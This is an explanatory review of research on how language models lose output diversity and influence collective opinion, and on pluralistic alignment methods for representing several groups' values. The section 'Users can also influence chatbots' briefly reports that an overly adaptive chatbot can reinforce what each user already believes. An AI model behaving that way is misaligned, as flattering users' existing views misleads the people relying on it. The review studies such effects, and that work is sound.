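
### Can selecting good data make collapse worse?

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it. This can prevent collapse if the filter covers the full range of good examples, but Qiao and colleagues show that it can cause collapse otherwise. Their "low-resource" case is an institution with little data of its own, such as a hospital that can't share patient records.

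Suppose a hospital treats mostly elderly patients and generates artificial records to train a diagnostic model. If it keeps the records that most resemble its own patients, it discards realistic records of children as errors. The next model generates even fewer records of children. Qiao and colleagues prove that repeating this selection moves the average towards the hospital's ideal example and shrinks the variance to zero, even when all earlier data stay in the collection. The variance falls at least as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ depends on the selection. If ψ were 0.5, 100 times as many rounds would reduce the variance by a factor of ten.

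One proposed remedy is to let several institutions build a common reference without exchanging raw records. In experiments, this reduced the loss of variety when each institution's data were skewed. It works only if the other institutions have the cases that are missing locally.

The study did not test minority languages or cultures, but the mechanism could apply to them. A filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia could repeatedly reject synthetic text in a dialect, even if it is good. Preference training poses a similar risk. Qiao and colleagues cite other theoretical work in which repeated selection by human preference also eliminates variety.

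### The lock-in hypothesis

The two processes could form a loop, in which models influence people and later models learn from those people. Sourati and colleagues describe such a loop in their review of language, perspective and reasoning. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical model of the loop and defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas or values becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish.

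In their model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making noisy observations of it. The AI learns from the people's beliefs and gives each person its combined estimate, and the people do not talk to each other. Each belief comes with a level of confidence, which grows as follows:

person's new confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × AI's confidence

AI's new confidence = own evidence + λ₁ × sum of the people's confidence

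Here λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. The mistake is that people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. After two steps, old confidence returns to them multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Lock-in occurs when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both trust values at 0.2, the product of the three numbers is 4, so confidence in old beliefs quadruples every two steps. New observations arrive too slowly to outweigh those beliefs, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value that reflects chance errors in its first few observations. With both trust values at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so old errors fade and the group finds the right answer.

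The condition is easy to meet with millions of users if trust stays the same as the group grows. But if the AI simply averages its users' beliefs, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the product equals λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall in larger groups, and that fact-checking and AI knowledge from sources independent of its users work against lock-in.

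They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each holding an opinion taken from an online debate forum. In every round, another copy of the model summarised all the opinions, and the simulated people consulted it before revising their own. On all four topics, the opinions started spread out and ended clustered near one extreme. But the same model played every role, the simulated people were instructed to trust the summarising copy as an authority, and none of them received new evidence. The simulation shows that the loop can produce convergence under conditions that favour it, but not how often this happens among people.

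A feedback loop can also amplify bias without retraining. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who communicate through an AI that slightly distorts their messages, and in the model the bias grows as people influence each other. Human participants may partly counteract convergence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AI systems lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and variety better.

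### Is there evidence of lock-in in real use?

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted concepts from the users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is

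D = 1 − ln(average of |T|/|T_uv|) / ln|T|

where |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |T_uv| is the number in the smallest branch that contains both members of a random pair. D is 1 if every pair has only the whole tree in common, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

The results were mixed. Over time, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards when each of three new model versions arrived, as one would expect if newer models had learned from users and reinforced their ideas. For one version, however, the result depended on the measure. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

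Qiu and colleagues regard this as early evidence and don't know why diversity dropped when new versions arrived. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. More fundamentally, the messages show what people discussed, which may not be what they believed. For example, if someone asks about abortion every week instead of asking about ten different issues, their conversations are narrower, but their views may not have changed.

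A trial by Abdulhai and colleagues measured opinions more directly. In it, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a language model. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The trial assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

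Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 1,506 people, some of whom wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant influenced both what these people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards, so the effect can go beyond style.

A change of opinion is not always harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analysed 4,088 conversations about public policy. Afterwards, people's answers had moved by an average of 0.94 or 1.30 points on a 0 to 10 scale, depending on the set of questions. Some of this movement may have occurred because people don't always answer the same question the same way. The average shifts resembled those in deliberative polls, where people change their minds after an organised discussion. Different models had similar effects, which is consistent with the concern that a few similar systems could push everyone the same way, but also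 with the simpler explanation that people respond to similar arguments.

Users can also influence chatbots. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked both sides of conversations on controversial topics and warns that a chatbot that adapts too readily can reinforce what each user already thinks. This could entrench individual opinions without making the population more uniform, since users who started with different views would each hear their own views repeated.

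The evidence that AI influences style is therefore stronger than the evidence that it entrenches values. For values to become entrenched, changed opinions would have to persist, enter the training data of later models, and return to users often enough to outweigh new evidence and other people's views. The studies of opinion measured only a model's first effect on its users. The WildChat data cover several model versions but do not record what users believed.

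## Can variety be restored by prompting, decoding or retraining?

The remedies range from changing how software draws words from a finished model (decoding), which takes the least compute, to pretraining a new model, which takes the most. Changes to decoding settings have helped least in published tests. Asking for several answers at once often increases variety considerably but can lower the answers' quality. Training can make answers both more varied and better on average, although most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods.

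### Why isn't a higher temperature enough?

The same temperature applies to every token, whether it decides the idea or only the wording. Suppose a model begins 99% of its metaphors about time with a river. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 lowers this share only to 98%. The rest of the sentence varies more, because several words were already plausible there, so the model mostly produces the same metaphor in different words. Raising the temperature changes the ideas more when the most common ones are less dominant, as they were in the metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues.

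A much higher temperature makes a model more likely to give rare answers, but also more likely to produce nonsense. For example, a model might give coffee an 88% probability of being the next word, tea 9% and maté 2%, with the last 1% shared among 10,000 unsuitable words.

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Min-p, then temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 88% | 42% | 82% |
| Tea | 9% | 9% | 18% |
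| Maté | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| All unsuitable words | 1% | 46% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1.5, each unsuitable word is still very unlikely, but together they take almost half of the probability. Tea gains nothing.

Min-p sampling is meant to prevent this by removing every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cutoff in the example is 4.4%, which removes the nonsense but also the maté. If the software applies the temperature before the cutoff, maté stays, with a probability of about 6%. Two older rules are top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, and top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a fixed total probability.

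*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reports that it gives better quality and diversity than other methods, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the paper's data and found no consistent advantage. The original analysis had left out the human ratings of ordinary sampling, a third of the total. After correction for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better than ordinary or top-p sampling in only one of 12 comparisons. A second human study found advantages for min-p at high temperatures, but it scored lower there than at milder settings. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same number of settings for each method on school mathematics problems, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the alternatives. Min-p may therefore improve text generated at an excessive temperature without making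 it better than text generated at a sensible one.

### Valid words in the wrong order

In May 2026, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, proposed an explanation for these disappointing results. They define validity as the probability that a model's answer is acceptable, and diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the number that exist:

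diversity = exp(H) / |V|

H is the entropy of the valid answers, calculated with natural logarithms, and |V| is the number of valid answers. If coffee and tea are the only valid answers, a model that splits its answers 70/30 has a diversity of 0.92, and one that always answers coffee has a diversity of 0.5.

One explanation for the conflict between validity and diversity is that the model's probabilities have two faults. Poor order calibration means some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. Poor shape calibration means a few valid tokens receive most of the probability, while the other valid tokens share a long tail with invalid ones.

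To examine the order, the researchers tried many next tokens, let the model complete the text after each, and had another language model judge whether the result was valid. Valid tokens were mixed with invalid ones far down the ranking. Any cutoff therefore loses some valid tokens or admits some invalid ones, and larger models separated the two only slightly better. The losses multiply over a text. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 11% of the valid texts remain possible.

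The researchers then estimated how much variety a better filter could recover. For the first two tokens of each answer, they allowed only tokens that the judge had found valid. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 without a filter. For each alternative, they used the settings that gave the most variety with at least 80% validity. Results varied widely around these averages.

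Even when a model ranks every valid token above every invalid one, the shape of its probability distribution can make it hard to get output that is both valid and varied. When asked for a random American state, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens first, so keeping exactly that number of tokens gave full validity and full diversity. The standard cutoff rules cut in the wrong place. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove a limit on what adjusting temperature alone can achieve. They assume that each token in the ranking is less likely than the previous one by a constant factor, which is only roughly true of real probabilities. Under this assumption, as the required validity approaches 100%, diversity can be at most about (1/2)^m, where m is the number of points at which the text could validly continue in more than one way. With ten such points, the limit is about 0.1%.

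These results apply to temperature and to cutoffs on a ranked list, but not to rewording the prompt, which changes the probabilities those methods start from.

### Verbalized sampling

A user can ask for several answers in one request, so the model can take its earlier answers into account when writing the next. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of draws from a stated distribution. For an uneven split between two options, the error was 0.30 with one draw per request and 0.06 with two. An uneven split between five options needed a longer list, with the error falling from 0.50 with one draw to 0.20 with five and 0.01 with ten.

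The standard prompt in *Verbalized Sampling* requests a list of five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numerical probability. A program can then draw one response according to those probabilities. If the model lists coffee at 60%, tea at 30% and maté at 10%, the program returns tea 30% of the time. Another version of the prompt requests only responses with a probability below 10%, which favours unusual ones.

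According to the paper, each kind of request has its own most typical response. For "Tell me a joke about coffee" it is one particular joke, while for a request for a distribution it is a varied set. In the travel study by Huang and colleagues, for example, a single request for a distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations, with an effective number of about 16 to 19, while repeated requests for one destination produced almost no variety.

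In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of an ordinary prompt. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Human raters also rated the similarity of pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One text per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
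| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes, but for poems and stories the probabilities seem to have added more than the list did.

The method also produced more useful training data. The researchers had models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each kind of prompt and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8%. It fell to 30.6% after training on the repetitive problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

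### Is a plain list just as good?

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for a plain list of as many valid answers as possible worked better than verbalized sampling, which also asks for each answer's probability. The paper measured coverage, the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of the highest possible total. On simple questions such as naming a country in North America, GPT-4o reached 90% coverage after 50 answers with the plain list and 69% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 3.1 8B reached 89% and 79%. Adding probabilities to the plain-list prompt raised coverage by one point for Llama and lowered it by six for GPT-4o. Plain lists also did slightly better on more open requests.

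The two papers may disagree because their lists differ in length. Verbalized sampling usually requests five answers at a time, so a model can repeat the same five in the next list, whereas a model writing one long list must keep finding new answers. The plain list also did best with short answers, and requesting 50 complete stories in one reply would be impractical.

Long lists have a drawback. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of a set of real chatbot requests, choosing a model at random for each request.

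| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Answers became shorter, and later items in a list were usually worse than earlier ones. A program that returns one item from a list should therefore choose at random from a short list, because the first item is probably the usual favourite.

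### Sending each request to a different model

Because models tend to give partly different answers, a developer can also add variety by choosing the model that best suits each request. Liu and colleagues tested this on 18 open models. On the chatbot requests, the best single model reached 23.8% coverage, and choosing the best model for each request would have raised this to 33.0%.

Finding the best model for each request by trial would mean running all 18, so the researchers trained a router on 700 requests. For each model, a small classifier uses the model's internal representation of the request to predict whether that model will do best. The router reached 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible improvement.

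The router improved the quality of the answers but not their variety. The best single model, a version of OLMo 2 with only one billion parameters, gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 with an average quality of 3.0. The models the router chose gave 38.1 distinct answers with a quality of 3.6, but took two to three times as long because they were often larger. On a different set of questions, the router's advantage over the best single model was not statistically significant. Choosing two models per question did help, but mixing more than two brought no further benefit.

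### Rewarding answers that differ

Training can address the problem directly by changing what earns a reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their method DARLING. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgements decides which of them mean the same. Each answer's reward is

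reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose a model gives eight equally good answers, seven suggesting coffee and one suggesting tea. Each coffee answer differs from only one of the other seven answers, so it keeps a seventh of its reward, while the tea answer differs from all seven and keeps its full reward. Training therefore makes tea more common until the two drinks are about equally frequent. If their quality scores differ, the rewards balance when the drinks' shares match the ratio of their scores, ignoring the KL penalty. Scores of 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea would give a 70/30 split, whereas ordinary reward maximisation would give only coffee.

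Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 chatbot requests to compare DARLING with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards only quality. GPT-4o determined the win rates by comparing each model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None further | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
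| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None further | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING mainly prevented the loss of variety that GRPO caused in the smaller model, but it added variety in the larger one. For example, when asked where to buy a leather wallet, the larger model recommended Amazon all four times before training. After training, it recommended Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. Li and colleagues suggest that quality also improved because the model explored more kinds of answer during training.

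### Annotation-anchored training

Another approach separates the choice of subject from the writing. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, a language model adds short tags for topics, places, people and actions to the pretraining documents, and the new model learns to write the tags before the text. The fine-tuning examples have tags as well, but the researchers exclude these from the loss. Fine-tuning then changes how the model writes about a subject without directly changing how it chooses one. If z is the set of tags, x the prompt and y the answer, the aim is

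P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z), summed over all z

R comes from pretraining and Q from fine-tuning. Suppose pretraining teaches a model to choose the tag "tea" 30% of the time, but nearly all the fine-tuning examples are about coffee. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to choose coffee. If the tags are protected, the model should still choose tea 30% of the time, and then write about it in the style of the examples.

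The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and measured the entropy of eight features of the stories the models generated, including location, genre and narrative structure. For the largest model, average entropy was 8.56 in the ordinary base version, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method. The new method thus avoided about 85% of the loss. By the same calculation, it avoided 73% and 56% for the two smaller models. Its accuracy on nine standard tests was within about 1.5 points of that of ordinary fine-tuning.

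Both parts of the method are needed for its full effect. With tags added only during fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter model reached an entropy of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. Developers therefore can't get the full benefit for an existing model without repeating its pretraining. The experiments stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the variety would survive preference training.

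### Mode-conditioned training

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to play several numbered roles. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with an instruction such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a larger bonus the more it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching to another language, which are easy ways to appear different. Users can run the trained model in several roles to get varied answers, or leave the role out to get a single answer.

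With its written reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B named about 18 different shades of blue in 100 attempts before training and 40 after. On open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, average embedding distance rose from 0.132 to 0.482, and an effective number based on the Vendi score rose from 1.83 to 4.40. Training had used other requests from the same collection. The method also increased variety when the model suggested scientific hypotheses, but made little difference when it proposed a future paper from earlier research.

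Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. With another model, GLM-4-9B, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 22% to 85%. Training for variety is unlikely to have taught that much mathematics, so better-formatted answers may explain part of the gain.

### Do ideas vary, or only wording?

A method that optimises a measure of variety tends to look best on that measure. Mode-conditioned training rewards embedding distance, which more than tripled on the *Artificial Hivemind* requests. The score from a separate classifier, which judges whether answers differ in meaning, rose much less, from 0.400 to 0.472. When asked for a well-received book, the six roles named six different titles, but four contained the word "night".

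DARLING gives better evidence that ideas change, because it rewards and counts differences in meaning. However, the benchmark's classifier for deciding whether answers are equivalent agreed with people only 79% of the time. The human ratings for verbalized sampling don't depend on a classifier, and its examples show changes of plot. With ordinary prompting, three stories beginning "Without a goodbye" were all about a woman called Elara who had vanished. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed.

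Outputs in such examples may still be similar at a deeper level. In *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, stories still converged on the same emotional arcs after training meant to preserve variety. In the reanalysis of *Artificial Hivemind*, rewording the prompts made the embeddings more spread out but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

### What happens to quality and safety?

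The 2026 conference abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* reports gains in variety without any loss of safety or factual accuracy. The full paper reports that both plain lists and the standard version of its method lowered writing quality, though less in larger models. In those larger models, quality improved with versions in which the model first reasons step by step or is asked for further lists over several turns.

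The researchers measured the average accuracy of mode-conditioned training without the roles, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the varied answers. With written reasoning switched on, the average distance between answers to the *Artificial Hivemind* requests reached 0.909, a similarity of 0.09. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of 0.11 in the reanalysis, which used a different embedding model, so some of the varied answers may have strayed from the request. On another set of creative prompts, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in the same setting.

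*Forty Shades of Blue* also retrained Qwen3-8B with DARLING. Average accuracy hardly changed after training on the kind of data DARLING originally used (62.7%), but fell to 57.9% with the paper's own data. This suggests that results may not transfer between models and datasets, although researchers may also tune a rival method less carefully than its developers would.

The tests of these three training methods covered knowledge, reasoning and writing, but not harmful requests. A model that gives more kinds of answer may also give more kinds of bad advice in response to such requests.

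### Do rare answers gain?

More variety does not necessarily mean fairer representation. Verbalized sampling comes closest to restoring the proportions in the training data. Ordinary prompts for an American state kept producing California and Texas. When *Verbalized Sampling* instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution of states, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12). But states that people rarely write about remain rare in such a distribution, as do minority customs. Annotation-anchored training has the same limitation because it keeps the subjects of the pretraining data in their original proportions.

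DARLING and mode-conditioned training can make a rare answer more common than it is in the data, but only if the model produces that answer during training. An answer with a probability of 2% appears in 15% of groups of eight answers, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in fewer than 0.1%. A rare answer that does appear earns the same bonus as any other unusual answer of equal quality, so the reward does not distinguish between a minority's established view and an arbitrary novelty.

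Models can still produce much of the missing variety when asked for lists. Most models tested by Liu and colleagues named over 90% of the correct answers to simple questions when they gave enough answers per question. No comparable set of correct answers exists for values or customs, and these studies counted distinct answers without checking which groups would recognise them as their own.

### Can a finished model be varied enough?

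Prompting can restore some of the diversity a model loses in post-training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after DPO kept only 24% of its base model's embedding diversity on poems with ordinary prompting, but 67% with verbalized sampling, so training had made the alternatives hard to reach without erasing them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* places the loss in a model's learned weights, but its evidence comes from a single change to how the model answers, leaving out the written reasoning, so it does not show that only retraining can help.

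The claim that inference-time methods can't suffice is therefore well supported for temperature and cutoffs, but too strong for prompting. In the annotation study, asking for several different stories at once narrowed the gap in variety with the base models but didn't close it. Closing it fully may not be desirable, since some of a base model's variety is text that ignores the request.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of prompting and training. Its method fine-tunes a model on several deliberately different answers to each prompt and adds random noise to the embeddings of a few special markers in the input. The model learns to give different answers for different noise, so new noise at each request produces variety. The table shows results for stories by Qwen2.5-7B. Diversity is the average embedding distance times 100, and language models judged quality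 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| PRISM without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Verbalized sampling improved both scores without training, and PRISM reached about the same diversity with better quality. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B and on a second writing task. The result without noise also supports the advice in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to use a broader range of fine-tuning data, which takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. However, these models were small, and verbalized sampling works better in larger ones, so the advantage of retraining could be smaller for the models most people use.

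## How can a model represent more than one group's values?

When people disagree, a developer who trains one model on their preferences needs a rule for combining those preferences, and different rules favour different answers. Ordinary preference training already applies such a rule, whether or not the developer intended it. Other approaches protect the worst-off group, present several views, adapt to each user, or give each answer as often as people in a population hold that opinion.

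### Average or worst-off?

Suppose group A makes up 70% of a model's users and group B 30%. Answer X scores 10 for A and 1 for B, while answer Y scores 7 for both. The average score is 7.3 for X (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1) and 7.0 for Y, so a developer who maximises the average chooses X. A developer who maximises the score of the worst-off group chooses Y. They disagree about whether a gain of 6 points for B justifies a loss of 3 points for the larger group.

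The second rule can make most users much worse off to help a few slightly. Suppose B shrinks to 1% of users, and the only alternative to X is an answer Z that scores 2 for everyone. X averages 9.9, but protecting the worst-off group still means choosing Z. That choice lowers the score by 8 points for 99% of users and raises it by 1 point for the rest.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules between these extremes. If group g has share s and score u, the overall score is

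W = (Σ s(g) u(g)^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0, this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as α rises, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the rule uses the geometric mean.

| Rule | X, B is 30% | Y | X, B is 1% | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 7.3 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| α = 1 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| α = 2 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
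| Worst-off group only | 1.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The middle rules protect the group of 30% without letting the group of 1% decide for everyone. But choosing α is still a value judgement, and the calculation assumes that a score of 7 means the same to every person. Some philosophers deny that values can be traded off on a single scale.

The conflict is greatest when everyone must get the same answer. A model that could tell the groups apart would give X to group A and Y to group B, for an average score of 9.1 and no score below 7.

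### The voting rule hidden in preference training

Raters usually compare answers rather than score them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

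Suppose 60% of raters prefer coffee to tea and tea to maté, while 40% prefer tea to maté and maté to coffee. Coffee wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other drinks, so its Borda count is 0.6. Tea wins 40% against coffee and 100% against maté, so its Borda count is the average, 0.7. The reward model therefore scores tea highest, although most raters like coffee best. If the developer leaves maté out of the comparisons, coffee wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head to head, a known weakness.

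Preference training therefore doesn't always favour the majority's first choice, and the result can depend on which other answers the raters see. Raters can also gain by lying. If the coffee drinkers in the example claim to prefer maté to tea, tea's count falls to 0.4 and coffee wins.

Comparisons also don't record how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. If 80% of users lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grants and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning them raises the average by 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons,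 however many it has. Preference training does recover this ranking when disagreement affects all answers in the same way.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit this can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average divided by the average a method achieves, in the worst case. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and k measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

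(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 5, this is 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in comparisons, comes close to this limit. For large k, the distortion of RLHF is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with k when training also has to keep the model close to the reference model. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller. Nash learning also does not solve the Pell Grant problem, because with only two answers to choose from and no reference model to stay close to, it picks the answer the majority prefers.

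### One reward for two groups

If two groups have different preferences, a single reward model learns a weighted average that may suit neither. Suppose group A, with 70% of the raters, prefers short answers in 90% of comparisons, and group B prefers them in 20%. The pooled rate is 69%, which is 21 percentage points too low for A and 49 too high for B. In general, with two groups, each group's error is the difference between their rates multiplied by the other group's share of the raters.

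In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when a model is trained on a single reward. The bound rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. This impossibility result, as they call it, applies to a reward model that doesn't receive the rater's group as input. A single model that did could in principle learn each group's preferences.

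Their method learns a separate reward model for each group without needing group labels. Much like k-means, it assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats. It then trains the language model π to

maximise min over groups u of E[r_u(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

As in group DRO, each step favours the worst-off group, here the one with the lowest expected reward. But comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so the developer also has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale. Otherwise, adding 5 points to every reward in one group could change which group counts as worst off without changing anyone's choices.

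In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of raters. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

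| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance. Judged by the minority's preferences, language models trained with that reward model beat the original model in about 45% of comparisons on each of three datasets. Models trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60%, and they also did slightly better when judged by the majority's preferences.

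However, the only training data Chakraborty and colleagues describe for the separate rewards comes from two groups of equal size. The fairer comparison is therefore with a single reward also trained on equal groups, which reached 52% to 54%. With only 50 test prompts, the remaining difference could be due to chance. The experiments also don't show whether the method could find a group as small as 1%, which clustering methods often miss.

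### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

MaxMin-RLHF still trains a model towards one compromise. Pluralistic alignment aims more broadly to represent several groups' values, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. Suppose someone asks whether duty to family should outweigh personal ambition.

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers in its response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
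- A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective it is given, such as that of a religious tradition.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The third form suits simulated surveys better than advice, because a person asking for advice would get only one view, picked at random. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions.

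A developer must also specify whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures matches the overall 50/50 split but misrepresents both groups. The paper's survey of 70 works found none that met its criteria for testing whether a model covers the range of views within a country or subgroup.

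### Do models show the range of views?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of the US population, 1,208 people, to rate how well responses from eight models represented their views. The test used 60 questions. The researchers grouped participants by opinion and counted a group as covered if its ratings passed a threshold. The models covered 35% to 41% of the groups on average, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest.

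A neutral tone doesn't solve this problem. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that coverage in this benchmark had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A cautious, centrist answer may leave people on both sides feeling unrepresented.

Listing more views doesn't always improve a response, because the model may invent some of them. Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate coverage, the share of people's positions that a response includes, from validity, the share of the response's positions that people actually hold. If people hold five positions and a model lists four, one of them invented, coverage is 60% and validity is 75%.

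### Can a model adopt a perspective faithfully?

A model can change its answers a lot when instructed to take a group's perspective and still misrepresent that group. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and a model answers yes 50% of the time by default and 90% of the time when instructed to answer as a member of the group. The instruction has moved the model from 10 points below the true figure to 30 points above it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring whether steering brings a model's answers closer to the group's observed answers, and including questions that different groups answer similarly.

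*POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. Most could argue for more extreme versions of their own left-liberal defaults. Newer Llama models had a wider range, covering up to half of the political map.

Matching a group's decisions may not be enough to represent its values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models applying the policies of different organisations. In one domain, models made similarly accurate decisions even though they differed widely in how closely they followed the intended reasoning.

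### Can training match a population's answers?

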